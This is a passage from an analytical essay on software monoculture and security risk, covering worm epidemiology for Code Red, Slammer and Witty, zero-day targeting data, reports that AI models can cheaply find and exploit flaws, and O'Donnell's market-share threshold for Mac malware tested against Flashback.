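The computer scientist Mark Stamp gave the clearest reasoning for the targeting claim in *Risks of Monoculture* (2004). He pointed out that biological attackers find their targets at random, whereas people who write malware can choose theirs and will find a monoculture more tempting because the results are more spectacular. He thought this made the case for diversity stronger in computing than in biology. This argument about incentives is sensible, but Stamp did not test it either. His main example was Blaster, which infected more than 1.4 million systems in under a month. As with WannaCry, the size of the outbreak doesn't show why its author chose Windows.

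### Would a 50% cap have helped?

The report's most concrete proposal was that no operating system should have more than 50% of the installed base in a critical industry or a government. Geer and colleagues wrote that this "would moot monoculture risk", but gave no calculation to support the figure.

The model that Staniford and colleagues fitted to Code Red can be used to estimate the effect of capping Windows at 50% of machines instead of 94%. The cap would roughly halve the number of vulnerable machines, and *K*, the initial compromise rate, would fall in proportion. Starting from one machine, Code Red needed about 7.1 hours to infect half of its 359,000 potential victims at a *K* of 1.8. With 180,000 potential victims and a *K* of 0.9, it would have needed about 13.4 hours. It would still have infected all 180,000 eventually, so the cap would have protected owners who moved to another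 system but only delayed infection for the rest, by about six hours.

How much those hours help depends on the worm. Code Red stopped spreading after 14 hours, and by then it would have reached about 112,000 machines, less than a third of the number it actually reached. Slammer spread within minutes, so its victims would have gained only minutes.

The cap does more if owners clean their machines quickly. Suppose that early in an outbreak each infected machine infects three others before its owner cleans and patches it. In the standard epidemic model with recovery, the worm eventually reaches 94% of the vulnerable machines. With half as many vulnerable machines, each infected machine infects only 1.5 others, and the worm reaches 58% of the vulnerable machines, or 29% of the original number. The cap prevents a large outbreak if each infected machine would have infected fewer than two others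 without it.

All of these results assume that the cap applies to everybody. *CyberInsecurity* proposed it only for governments and critical industries, although it said that most of the growth in vulnerable machines was among ordinary consumers. A worm that scanned the whole Internet would therefore find almost as many Windows machines as before, and the Windows half of a ministry would be infected nearly as fast as the whole ministry would have been without the cap. The cap would slow only a worm that concentrated on the local network, as Code Red II did.

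Inside a single organisation the case for a mixture is better, and a formula in Geer's 2005 column helps to show why. He assumed that once one machine in a company catches an infection, all the others will catch it too. If each of *y* employees has a chance *x* of bringing one in, the chance that the company falls is

1 − (1 − *x*)<sup>*y*</sup>.

With 5,000 employees, this reaches 50% when *x* is only about 1 in 7,200. If half of the employees used a different operating system, and infections couldn't cross from one to the other, each group of 2,500 would have a √0.5, or about 71%, chance of escaping and a 29% chance of losing all its machines. The chance of losing every machine in the company would drop from 50% to less than 9%, and the risk to the average machine from 50% to 29%. The chance of losing at least one of the two groups would still be 50%.

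The risk per machine falls because any colleague on the same system could pass on an infection, and each system now has half as many users. As with the random-scanning worm, contagion alone makes the more common platform riskier to use.

The case for mixing systems depends on infections staying within one kind of system. Experts at a US Air Force workshop, which Schneider reported on in 2008, were worried about what they called trust attacks. Machines inside one network often trust each other, so an intruder who controls one can use it to take over the rest, whatever software they run. In such a network, a mixture of systems helps the intruder because it offers more flaws to choose from for the first break-in.

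An attacker can also write two exploits instead of one. The 2003 report mentions that the Nimda worm could spread through any of five vulnerabilities. A worm with one exploit for each of two systems would find as many victims as before the cap, so the cap's only benefit would be the extra work of writing the second exploit. Schneier, who co-wrote the report, later accepted much of this objection. In *Software Monoculture* (2010), he wrote that hundreds of varieties protect South American potatoes, and that in these terms "two is little better than one".

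Geer cited a finding by Sean Gorman of George Mason University that security worsens sharply when a single platform reaches 43% of the machines that communicate with each other. If that is right, two systems with 50% each would both be past the threshold, and the cap would be too high. The random-scanning model, however, has no threshold at a fixed share, because spread in that model depends on the number of vulnerable machines.

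### The case for sameness

The magazine printed Geer's column with a reply by Dave Aucsmith of Microsoft. Aucsmith argued that organisations standardise to save money on buying, running and maintaining their machines, and that a company with its own custom software would have to rewrite it for each additional platform. He pointed out that an airline doesn't fly as many types of aircraft as possible just to guard against a design defect that grounds one type. The comparison is fair for costs but not for security, because a defect in one aircraft doesn't spread to the next and airlines don't face thousands of people searching for defects to exploit.

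Aucsmith also said computers were already diverse where it mattered, in their antivirus software, firewalls and other defences. Living things vary in their resistance to disease but share much of their basic biochemistry, and he thought computers could likewise share an operating system. The security specialist Marcus Ranum denied that there was a monoculture at all, arguing that no two Windows machines had the same patches, settings and antivirus software. In the Boston debate Geer replied that a monoculture doesn't need identical machines, only a critical level of shared vulnerability.

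Geer's definition seems more useful, because a worm's targets need to share only the flaw it exploits. Code Red's victims presumably differed in many other ways. Yet Ranum and Aucsmith were right that differences in defence can greatly reduce the number of machines a worm can infect. Schneier cited the Storm worm, which reached between one and ten million of more than a billion possible victims, or at most about 1%. Storm is an imperfect example because it spread largely through e-mails that tricked people into running it, so its reach depended on their caution as well as their software.

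At the Boston debate, Charney argued against diversity as a remedy. *Security Experts Debate Danger of Computing Monoculture* (Fisher, 2004) reports him pointing out that Slammer had infected a tiny fraction of 1% of the machines on the Internet, yet its traffic had measurably affected the network. If so few machines can do that, he said, the world would need millions of operating systems, not two. This is a strong objection to diversity as a way to protect the network from congestion, but a weaker one to diversity as a way to keep some machines uninfected, which was the report's main aim. Slammer is also an odd example for either side of an argument about Windows' share of desktops, because it attacked a Microsoft database program that most desktops did not run.

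RedMonk's *monoculture or mass hysteria* (2003) accepted that a mixture of desktop systems might protect a company from a rare disaster, but objected that the company's staff would then have to watch for flaws in two systems instead of one. Whittaker (2003), in *No clear answers on monoculture issues*, agreed that nobody wants a single attack to compromise every machine on the Internet. But he called it naive to imply that monoculture was the main cause of the problem and that destroying it was the cure. The report discussed complexity and slow patching at length, but its summary gave grounds for this criticism by stating that avoiding a monoculture was the only way to stop machines from all being vulnerable at once.

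The most developed reply considered how attackers would respond. In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, Birman and Schneider (2009) defended a monoculture combined with automated diversity, in which a program randomly changes the internal details of each copy of the software. In slides for the Air Force, they reasoned that once a uniform configuration had removed most setup mistakes, attackers would turn to flaws in the software itself, so the copies should differ in ways that make an exploit fail on most of them. They advised the Air Force to go ahead with its uniform desktops and move quickly to Windows Vista, which randomised part of its memory layout.

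Birman and Schneider thus expected attackers to switch to another kind of attack when defences changed, not to another platform. A blog post from CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, assessed a similar plan for US government desktops differently. It said that a common desktop would be easier to maintain from day to day but would probably be more vulnerable to zero-days, the flaws that attackers exploit before a fix exists.

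### The argument in 2020

Seventeen years after the report, Geer returned to the subject with Eric Jardine and Éireann Leverett. Geer, Jardine and Leverett broadened it from Microsoft to concentration of every kind, including cloud providers, social networks and shared code, and this time they stated the targeting claim as a thesis of its own:

1. Large platforms and organisations attract attacks, so concentration shifts the risk of being attacked towards them and away from smaller ones.
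2. Concentration can make the whole system more vulnerable, even though large providers are often better at security.
3. When a large platform or provider does fall, the damage is far greater than in a more distributed system.

They chose their cases largely because good data were available, and warned that the cases "are not systematic". In their view, the examples show that the logic is sound and has some evidence behind it, but don't show that concentration always has these effects.

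Support for the targeting thesis is mainly theoretical. Its proponents describe how malware writers concentrated on Windows and neglected the Mac, and explain this with formal models, including Adam O'Donnell's model of the share at which a second platform becomes worth attacking. Such a model shows what a profit-seeking attacker would do if the model's assumptions held. The proponents concede that Windows' greater appeal to attackers was "not necessarily just" due to the Mac's better security, but they don't compare infection rates on the two systems.

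To support the second thesis, they calculate how likely good defences are to fail under repeated attack. An organisation that stops 99.9% of attacks has less than a 1% chance of stopping all of the first 4,600 or so. The calculation assumes that each attack is an independent trial, which may be roughly true of thousands of different deceptive e-mails but is not true of a worm, because a machine with the right patch resists every copy. They also cite a study of 300 enterprises in which large firms took a median of 157 days longer than small ones to fix three-quarters of the flaws that nobody was yet exploiting. That is useful evidence about large organisations, but an organisation's size does not determine how common its platform is.

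The third thesis has the best evidence. In 2016 attackers flooded Dyn, a company that helped browsers find the addresses of websites, and disrupted the services of about 69 Internet companies, including Netflix, Spotify and Twitter. If each company had run its own address service, an attack on one would not have affected the others. The paper also reports that the median security incident costs $77,200 when it affects one organisation and $999,500 when it spreads to several. It describes this increase as out of proportion to the number of victims, because a typical incident that spreads has eight downstream victims for every organisation where it began. But divided among all nine, the cost per organisation is only about 1.4 times as high, so most of the increase comes from the larger number of victims.

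The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 was a correlated failure of this kind without an attacker. A hospital or airline with half of its computers on something other than Windows would have kept that half running, as the 2003 report's argument implies. But the decisive factor the disabled machines shared was CrowdStrike's software, which a cap on operating systems would not have covered.

### The dispute since 2025

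In September 2025 the US senator Ron Wyden wrote to the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission about ransomware attacks on health care organisations. In the letter, as quoted by Security Magazine, he blamed Microsoft's "culture of negligent cybersecurity" and its "de facto monopolization of the enterprise operating system market". He was combining bad software and market power, as critics did in 2003, and the two are just as hard to separate. Wyden cited an official count of more than 5,000 ransomware attacks in 2024, up 15% in a year, with no comparison between Windows and other systems.

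After attackers exploited Microsoft's SharePoint software, an opinion article in CyberScoop revived the argument about lock-in. It complained that Microsoft ties its office programs to a bundle whose top tier includes more than 30 products, and makes it difficult for customers to add software from other companies. Lawfare's *The Cyber Monoculture Risk* argued more narrowly that government agencies should buy communication systems from at least two suppliers, however good Microsoft's products are, because the danger is having a single point of failure.

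There is still no agreed way to measure that danger, though the Air Force workshop asked for a measure of diversity in 2008. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Risks Associated with IT Monoculture Needs Further Examination* notes that there is no specific threshold for a monoculture and that people rely on knowing one when they see it. The center ran an exercise in which a team playing Chinese state hackers attacked two fictional US agencies, one more uniform than the other. Afterwards it recommended that NIST, the US standards institute, define the types of monoculture and how organisations can measure the risk.

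A Microsoft outage in November 2026 brought the subject back into the news. In FedScoop's *Closed-source software makes for a bad government IT outlook* (2026), the former White House policy official Christopher Marcum called the outage a clear demonstration of what lock-in exposes the US government to. *Top national security advisor warned of Microsoft risks months ago* (cmwlsn, 2026) reported that Australia's top security adviser had told the government months earlier that its reliance on Microsoft created a risk of "disproportionate impact". He thought the dependence was a reason for closer ties with the company, and did not conclude that Australia should use less of its software.

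## The Witty worm and attacks on uncommon software

The Witty worm is the best evidence against the idea that uncommon software keeps its users safe from worms. On 19 March 2004 it began to destroy data on computers that ran firewall software from Internet Security Systems (ISS), a company much smaller than Microsoft. About 12,000 machines on the Internet were vulnerable, and the worm infected nearly all of them in 45 minutes. Researchers named it after a phrase in its code.

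Shannon and Moore (2004), in *The Spread of the Witty Worm*, tracked the outbreak with the same kind of monitoring that CAIDA had used to count Code Red's victims. The ISS products ran on Windows, according to the San Diego Supercomputer Center's *CAIDA Researchers Track the Wicked Witty Worm* (2004), but Witty could infect only a small fraction of Windows machines. Not even all ISS customers were vulnerable. Weaver and Ellis (2004), in *Analyzing the Attacker*, point out that the worm could infect only machines with one particular version of one component.

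Owners had almost no time to react. The security company eEye discovered the flaw on 8 March, and ISS had a corrected version ready the next day. But the release notes for one of ISS's main products did not mention a security fix, so that product's users had little reason to hurry. The public announcement came on 18 March, and the worm appeared a day later. Code Red's victims had had more than three weeks to react, and Slammer's about six months.

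Carelessness can't explain the result either, since everyone Witty infected had taken more care than most owners by installing a product to protect the machine. That product was rare, and the worm got in through it.

Witty also did more harm than earlier worms. Each infected machine sent 20,000 copies of the worm, overwrote a random piece of its own disk, and started again. Half of the infected machines had stopped sending copies within 12 hours, and Shannon and Moore think most of these had crashed. Witty resembled the snail's parasite more closely than Code Red did in this one respect, because it disabled many of its hosts.

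"Nearly all" slightly overstates the share of vulnerable machines that the worm infected. In *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event*, Kumar, Paxson and Weaver (2005) found that a mistake in how the worm picked addresses made it miss about a tenth of the Internet. They concluded that about 10% of the vulnerable machines escaped. Machines that were switched off that Friday evening would also have escaped, and no monitor would have counted them.

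Shannon and Moore concluded that worms could now compromise machines quickly "even in niches without a software monopoly". They added that a worm could spread through any minimally popular program with a flaw that attackers can reach over the Internet. Witty shows that this is possible, but not how often attackers would do it, because many other uncommon programs presumably had serious flaws in 2004, and nobody wrote a worm for them.

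### How fast scanning made up for rarity

Only one random address in about 358,000 led to a machine that Witty could infect, compared with one in 12,000 for Code Red, so Witty needed 30 times as many attempts for each new infection. But a machine infected with Witty sent an average of 357 packets a second, and one infected with Code Red managed about six. Witty's initial compromise rate was therefore

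*K* = (12,000 / 2<sup>32</sup>) × 357 × 3,600 ≈ 3.6 per hour,

which is twice Code Red's rate. At the height of the outbreak the average reached 970 packets a second, for a *K* of nearly 10.

Slammer and Witty spread faster than Code Red because Code Red spent most of its time waiting for replies. Slammer and Witty each fitted into a single packet and needed no reply, so the main limit on their speed was the infected machine's Internet connection.

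Slammer attacked Microsoft's database software, SQL Server, and infected at least 75,000 machines. Moore and colleagues estimated that each infected machine early on sent an average of about 4,000 scans a second. The table uses the same formula for all three worms.

| Worm | Vulnerable machines | Scans per second from each | Scans per victim found | *K* (per hour) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
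| Code Red, July 2001 | 359,000 | 6 | 12,000 | 1.8 | 23 minutes |
| Slammer, January 2003 | 75,000 | 4,000 | 57,000 | 250 | 10 seconds |
| Witty, March 2004, average rate | 12,000 | 357 | 358,000 | 3.6 | 12 minutes |
| Witty, March 2004, peak rate | 12,000 | 970 | 358,000 | 9.8 | 4 minutes |

The calculated figure for Slammer is close to what observers measured. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds and that the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. That doubling time would fit about 88,000 vulnerable machines, and Shannon and Moore estimate that Slammer infected between 75,000 and 100,000.

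For Witty, the peak rate fits the outbreak better than the average. CAIDA saw 110 infected machines in the first ten seconds. To grow from 110 machines to 90% of 12,000 in 45 minutes, a worm needs a *K* of about 9.2. With a *K* of 3.6, that growth would have taken nearly two hours. Kumar and colleagues describe the outbreak as lasting 75 minutes, which would require a *K* of about 5.5, but 75 minutes is also the length of the recordings they used. Most infected machines sent between 11 and 60 packets a second, while one sent 23,500 a second for at least an hour, so a well-connected minority must have done most of the scanning.

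Code Red had the most common target of the three worms but spread the slowest, because the number of vulnerable machines varied by a factor of 30 while the scan rate varied by a factor of more than 600. At Code Red's six scans a second, a machine infected with Witty would have needed almost 17 hours to find its first victim, and owners could have stopped the outbreak by cleaning their machines within half a day. A worm that scanned as fast as Slammer could spread even if its target were much rarer than Witty's. With only 1,000 vulnerable machines, its *K* would be about 3.4.

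In the summer of 2003, Moore and his co-authors wrote that a worm as fast as Slammer could infect 20,000 machines in under an hour. Witty confirmed the forecast about eight months later, with a smaller population of vulnerable machines and a slower scan rate than they had assumed.

Rarity had protected people from worms only by giving them time to patch or clean their machines, and 45 minutes is too little time to patch thousands of machines. If a worm can spread through either a common or a rare platform before people respond, it infects nearly every vulnerable machine on both, and the relative risk between them goes to about 1. Fast scanning therefore removed most of the protection that rarity had offered against contagion. Rarity may still have made attackers less likely to write a worm for a platform in the first place, but for Witty that depends on what its author was trying to do.

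### Did the author start from a list of targets?

Random scanning cannot explain how the Witty worm infected 110 machines in ten seconds. In that time, even the fastest sender Shannon and Moore recorded would have found less than one victim on average. They concluded that the worm's author had either prepared a list of vulnerable machines or launched the worm from machines he already controlled.

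Weaver and Ellis thought the worm was probably launched from machines its author already controlled. A list of vulnerable machines would have been hard to compile, because an outsider could not tell a vulnerable ISS installation from a safe one without attacking it. Nobody had reported any scanning beforehand. The first machines also stopped sending in a different way from later ones, which suggested they were running a separate program to launch the worm.

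A year later Weaver took a different view. With Abhishek Kumar and Vern Paxson, he used the packets that infected machines had sent to work out the state of their random-number generators, and from that reconstructed much of what each machine had done. They found that 135 of the victims were at a single US military site, and that 110 of these had appeared in the first ten seconds. These machines had run the ordinary Witty code, including the part that damaged their disks, so the worm's author had not been controlling them with another program. The team concluded that he had started from a list of targets. They speculated that he was an ISS "insider", since he seemed to know who used the product and had produced a working worm so soon after the announcement. A mailing-list post, *analysis of the Witty worm*, called the allegation gratuitous.

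In 2014 the blog Errata Security argued that there had been no list. Some ISS products watched all the traffic to a large block of addresses instead of protecting a single computer, and a packet sent to any address in the block could infect them. The military addresses belonged to Fort Huachuca in Arizona, which ran such sensors for the rest of the Army. In the formula for *K*, one sensor watching 65,000 addresses counts 65,000 times, so a hundred sensors with separate blocks would have been a target more than 500 times as large as all 12,000 machines counted singly. On this account, Witty infected the sensors in seconds and the individual machines over most of an hour.

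The blog also gave direct evidence of which machines infected which. Witty padded its packets with whatever was in the victim's memory, and part of that padding passed from one infection to the next. If the worm's author had started with a hundred machines, there should have been about a hundred versions of the inherited padding, but the blog reported two.

Kumar and colleagues considered this kind of explanation in 2005 and rejected it, because many of the early victims had begun to send packets before the worm had sent anything to their own local block of about 65,000 addresses. But if Errata Security is right about how the Army arranged its network, that test checked the wrong addresses, since the sensors had addresses in the fort's block but monitored traffic elsewhere. The case against a list therefore looks stronger, although it rests on one blog's reading of the packets and on rough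 guesses about how much of its address space the Army monitored.

The dispute matters because the list was the main evidence of a motive. An author who began with a list of Army machines was targeting the Army, and attacked ISS software because the Army used it, regardless of the software's share of the world's computers. Without the list, Witty looks more like Scalper, the 2002 worm that attacked Apache on FreeBSD, whose author seems to have used whatever exploit was available. Weaver and Ellis also suggested that the worm might have been an attack on ISS, meant to drive its customers to competitors. The damage to disks fits that idea better than it fits ordinary crime, because a criminal would have gained more by keeping control of the machines.

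None of these motives depends much on how common the target was. Somebody who wanted the most victims would have chosen more common software, but Witty's author may not have cared about the number of victims or about money. An attacker who does want to make money has to consider both how many machines an exploit will compromise and how much each one is worth.

### Valuable victims instead of numerous ones

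Records of zero-days give some idea of how skilled attackers choose which products to attack. A zero-day is valuable and may stop working once somebody notices it, so attackers are unlikely to choose the product casually. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, based on Google's own investigations and public reports.

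| Type of product | Zero-days in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Products for end users, such as phones, desktop systems and browsers | 47 (52%) |
| of which operating systems | 39 |
| Products for enterprises | 43 (48%) |
| of which security and networking products | 21 |

The enterprise share was the highest Google had recorded, up slightly from 46% in 2024. Fourteen of the year's zero-days affected edge devices, which sit between an organisation's network and the Internet. That is probably an undercount, because most of these devices can't run the software companies use to detect intruders.

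Security and networking products accounted for almost a quarter of all the zero-days, although they are far less common than phones and computers. If there were one for every hundred end-user devices, they would have had about 45 times as many zero-days per device. That ratio is a guess, but the rates would be equal only if there were almost one such product for every two end-user devices. This makes it less surprising that Witty attacked a security product.

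Attackers seem to choose these products for the access they give. An attacker who takes over a firewall is already inside the organisation's network, on a machine that few people monitor. Just over half of the zero-days that Google attributed to state espionage groups were in edge devices and security products. Criminals sometimes reason the same way. In 2025 a group using the name CL0P broke into organisations through Oracle's E-Business Suite, a package of business software, starting weeks before Oracle had a fix. The group then sent extortion demands to executives at those organisations. Very few of the world's computers run that package, but the companies that use it can afford to pay.

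Common platforms were still frequent targets. Operating systems were the largest category, and their count rose from 31 in 2024 to 39 in 2025. Large technology companies had more zero-days in their products than any other kind of vendor, which Charrier and colleagues attribute partly to these companies' dominance among consumers. But attackers who target common software don't always want to reach many victims. Companies that sell spyware to governments accounted for more of the attributed zero-days in 2025 than state espionage groups did, and they concentrate on phones and browsers. A customer who wants to spy on one journalist needs an exploit for whatever phone that journalist carries, which will usually be a common one.

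Enterprise products can still be common. Cisco and Fortinet, two of the security and networking vendors that attackers hit repeatedly, are large suppliers with many customers. A firewall may run on a tiny fraction of all machines and still protect a large fraction of big companies. An attacker interested only in big companies would regard it as a common platform, and could be following the popularity rule within that group. But 20 vendors had just one zero-day each in 2025, so attackers also exploited products from vendors well outside the leading few.

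Counts of zero-days have the same weakness as counts of malware samples, since attackers may have used one flaw against a single phone or against thousands of companies. Some attacks on phones need three or more flaws in a row, which inflates the count for phones. The counts are therefore better evidence of where attackers direct their effort than of the risk to any one machine.

Browsers were a favourite target in 2021 and 2022 but made up less than 10% of the zero-days in 2025, even though people kept using them. Charrier and his co-authors think browser makers had made their products harder to attack, but they also believe attackers have become better at hiding. If the drop is real, attackers responded to better defences and not to a change in installed share.

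Weak defences can also attract attackers directly, as the Mirai malware showed in 2016. Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of Internet-connected cameras, video recorders and home routers, largely by trying default passwords that owners had never changed. Its operators used the devices to flood other targets with traffic, and Mirai devices supplied much of the traffic that hit the address service Dyn that October. The devices came from many manufacturers, so buying an unusual brand gave an owner little protection. They shared a careless way of setting passwords, which can be widespread even when each affected product is rare. Small brands were also worth including because Mirai's operators did not have to develop an exploit for each product.

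### If exploits become cheap

The cost of writing an exploit has probably protected most uncommon software more than the slow spread of worms has. A program with a few thousand ordinary users may have many flaws, but an attacker who has to spend weeks on an exploit won't earn the money back. If the cost of an exploit falls by 90%, the attacker needs only a tenth as many victims to cover it. AI models that can write exploits cheaply would therefore make a lot of uncommon software profitable to attack.

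Some skilled attacks have clearly become cheaper. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models broke into the hardest simulated company network the institute had built, without human help, in every run they completed. The institute had not planted a way in, so the models had to find their own. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

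That run was the quickest of 12, so it understates the usual cost. The network also had no security staff watching it, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The test measured the cost of getting through a whole network, which differs somewhat from the cost of an exploit for one obscure program. Even so, if a skilled specialist would need days to do the same work, $50 is a tiny fraction of what the specialist would charge.

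The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, which a criminal using the public version would have to get around. Those safeguards may not hold attackers back for long. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a June warning from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. He takes it to mean that the agencies no longer believe anyone can limit these abilities to well-meaning users.

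Attackers already use AI, though mostly for simpler work. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The NCSC attributes the lower cost of attacks largely to automated hacking tools combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. But it says that none of the weaknesses involved were new, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks it had seen.

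The clearest change in real attacks is that searching for weaknesses takes less time and money, and this may matter more for rare systems than for common ones. The NCSC gives the example of a forgotten key or an unprotected interface, which might once have gone unnoticed for years and which an attacker can now find in minutes. A custom-built interface may be used by only one company, and its main protection was that nobody had a reason to spend time on it. Attackers need less reason to look when they have a tool that searches exhaustively and costs little to run.

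eEye found the flaws that Code Red and Witty used, and the worm writers only had to turn a published flaw into an exploit. AI may not have made finding and exploiting flaws easier to the same degree. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not establish how much better the model was at finding them in practice. Anthropic's programme to secure important software had found many flaws, but it had also spent far more on looking. If exploiting flaws became easy before finding them did, the uncommon programs in most danger would be those with a published flaw and owners who were slow to fix it. The institute's results in December suggest that newer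 models are also good at finding a way in.

NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks but not fundamentally change attackers' goals. Groups that look for valuable victims will probably keep doing so, with more products to choose from as exploits take less work to develop. A determined state could always attack a program that only three banks use, but ordinary criminals may now find it worthwhile too.

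Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws, but this may mainly benefit common software. The head of the NCSC said that major technology providers were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that Linux kernel developers had patched more than a thousand in one month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). In early November, officials had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Small vendors may not have the staff to check and release fixes at that pace, and some old programs have no one maintaining them. If attackers can search everything while only the large platforms get thorough repairs, a machine running rare software could be at greater risk than one running the market leader. The NCSC's warnings don't break down attacks by how common the software was, so it is too early to say whether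 this has begun.

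## Mac malware and the market share at which attack pays

In 2008 Macs made up around 5% of computers and had almost no malware. The blogger John Gruber thought market share could not fully explain this. He suspected that Windows users tolerated more unwanted software because their new machines often came full of promotional programs. But a small platform might also escape malware for purely economic reasons. O'Donnell (2008), in *When Malware Attacks (Anything but Windows)*, proposed a simple model of what criminals can earn from each platform, and used it to predict how common Macs would have to become before criminals attacked them.

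### O'Donnell's threshold

Suppose that a fraction *f* of computers run Windows and the rest are Macs. Every Windows machine has antivirus software that stops a fraction *d* of attacks, and no Mac has any. A computer of either kind is worth *v* to an attacker who takes it over. Averaged over all computers, malware for Windows then earns (1 − *d*)*fv* per machine, and malware for Macs earns (1 − *f*)*v*. Macs are the better target when

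(1 − *f*)*v* > (1 − *d*)*fv*.

The value *v* cancels out, and dividing by *f* gives (1 − *f*)/*f* > 1 − *d*. In other words, the number of Macs per Windows machine has to exceed the fraction of attacks that antivirus software misses. Written for the Mac's share of all computers, the condition is

1 − *f* > (1 − *d*) / (2 − *d*).

| Attacks that Windows antivirus stops (*d*) | Mac share above which Macs pay better |
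|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 80% | 16.7% |
| 90% | 9.1% |
| 93% | 6.5% |
| 99.7% | 0.3% |

O'Donnell assumed that antivirus software caught 80% of new malware, which puts the threshold at one-sixth of the market.

The model predicts that attackers will switch from Windows to Macs all at once, rather than gradually as the Mac's share grows. Below the threshold, every attacker does best to attack Windows, so a Mac is as safe when Macs have 15% of the market as when they have 5%. Above it, every attacker does best to attack Macs and ignore Windows. *Cybersecurity and Market Share in Digital Ecosystems with Network Externalities* (Arce, 2026), whose model also lets users choose their platform, describes O'Donnell's result as a dominant strategy, meaning a choice that is best for the attacker whatever users do. The result would explain Gruber's observation, because it predicts no attacks on Macs when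 they have 5% of the market.

### Flashback

In April 2012, malware called Flashback infected between 600,000 and 700,000 Macs. Macs had about 11% of the market, and Rik Farrow (2012) pointed out in *Musings* that by O'Donnell's calculation their users should have been safe for a while longer.

Flashback got in through Java, which lets the same program run on different operating systems. Attackers planted code on ordinary websites that sent visitors to a page with a malicious Java program. According to Doctor Web (2012), a Russian antivirus company, the attackers began exploiting two older flaws in February and switched to a newer one after 16 March. Oracle, which owns Java, had already fixed that flaw, but Apple insisted on preparing its own version of the fix and released it 48 days later. Because Java also runs on Windows, an exploit for the flaw may have needed little change to work on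 Macs. The attackers could then have had an easy opportunity that was unrelated to the Mac's market share.

Doctor Web diverted some of the infected machines' traffic to its own servers and counted the machines by their unique identifiers. It found more than 550,000 by 4 April, 57% of them in the United States and 20% in Canada. MacSurfer's *Second source confirms* reported that another company had counted at least 600,000, or about one Mac in 100. Kaspersky's *Cyber Threats in April 2012* (2012) put the total at 748,000 by the end of the month. All these counts come from companies that sell antivirus software, and they soon diverged. In eWeek's *Mac Flashback Malware Still Going Strong, Security Experts Say*, Symantec estimated that about 140,000 infected Macs remained after Apple's fix and Kaspersky estimated a little over 30,000, while Doctor Web denied that the number had fallen much.

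Scientific American's *Big Mac Attack* equated 17% of Mac users with 10 million people, which implies about 59 million Macs. Kaspersky's count of 748,000 Macs infected with Flashback would then be about 1.3% of the total. TechRadar's *Macs and malware* reported that BredoLab, a single network of hijacked Windows machines, had included 30 million computers before police shut it down in 2010. If Macs were between 5% and 7% of the world's computers, BredoLab had infected roughly 3% or 4% of the rest, two or three times Flashback's rate. Windows had many such networks, whereas Flashback was the largest outbreak Macs had ever had, so Macs were probably still safer per machine even in their worst month.

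Flashback was otherwise the kind of attack O'Donnell had in mind. Its operators made money from click fraud by hijacking victims' search results, so they wanted as many machines as possible and had little reason to care who owned them. The malware also looked for several security and programming tools on each Mac and stopped if it found any of them. Its developers could evidently do without the Macs that had antivirus software, which fits O'Donnell's assumption that few Macs had it.

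### Does better antivirus software rescue the model?

In an article carried by MacSurfer, Andy Greenberg of Forbes asked O'Donnell why the attack had come early. O'Donnell answered that Windows antivirus software had become better than he had assumed, which made Macs attractive to attackers at a lower market share. In a test that March, the worst product detected 93.1% of 300,000 malware samples and the best detected 99.7%. Greenberg put a detection rate of 93% into the formula and got a threshold of about 6.5% market share, which Macs had passed.

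O'Donnell's explanation predates the Flashback outbreak. His formula depended on *d* from the start, and in 2011 he had already told Computerwoche that better detection would lower the threshold. (The article gives the threshold for 90% detection as about 6%, but the formula gives 9.1%.) But nobody had settled on a value of *d* before the outbreak, and the range in the March test allows any threshold from 0.3% to 6.5%.

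With the corrected threshold, the model may predict the attack too early instead of too late. Greenberg remarked that Apple had passed 6.5% years earlier. If antivirus software had been that good for most of the time since, criminals should have turned to Macs well before 2012.

The answer also depends on which market share one uses. The 11% is close to the Mac's share in the United States, which Scientific American put at just over 10%, against roughly 7% worldwide. *OS X Mass Exploitation*, published on Kaspersky's Securelist, gave a world figure of just over 5% for 2011. By that figure, Macs had not yet reached even the lower threshold. The American share may be the right one for Flashback, given where its victims lived, but that is another choice made after seeing the result.

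The March test isn't a good measure of *d* either. Its 300,000 samples were presumably largely malware that antivirus companies had already seen, while a criminal needs to know whether this week's version will get through. Many Windows users also had no antivirus software. For the threshold to fall to 11%, defences would have to stop about 88% of attacks across all Windows machines, including the unprotected ones. If each product caught 93%, 94% of Windows users would have to run antivirus software.

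The model is still falsifiable in principle. Somebody could measure detection and market share every year, state the threshold in advance, and see what happens when Macs cross it. In practice, people have quoted O'Donnell's prediction as anything from 5% to 16.7%, and most outcomes could fit a prediction that loose.

One part of the model fails whatever the value of *d*. Flashback's creators attacked Macs while other criminals kept attacking Windows, but in the model all attackers choose the same platform unless the two pay exactly the same.

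### What the formula leaves out

Rivalry among attackers would explain why they divide between platforms. In O'Donnell's formula an attacker earns the same from Windows however many others are at work there. Suppose instead that the attackers on each platform share its takings equally. They will then spread out until each earns as much on one platform as on the other, and the fraction of attackers who choose Macs is

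(1 − *f*) / [(1 − *f*) + (1 − *d*)*f*].

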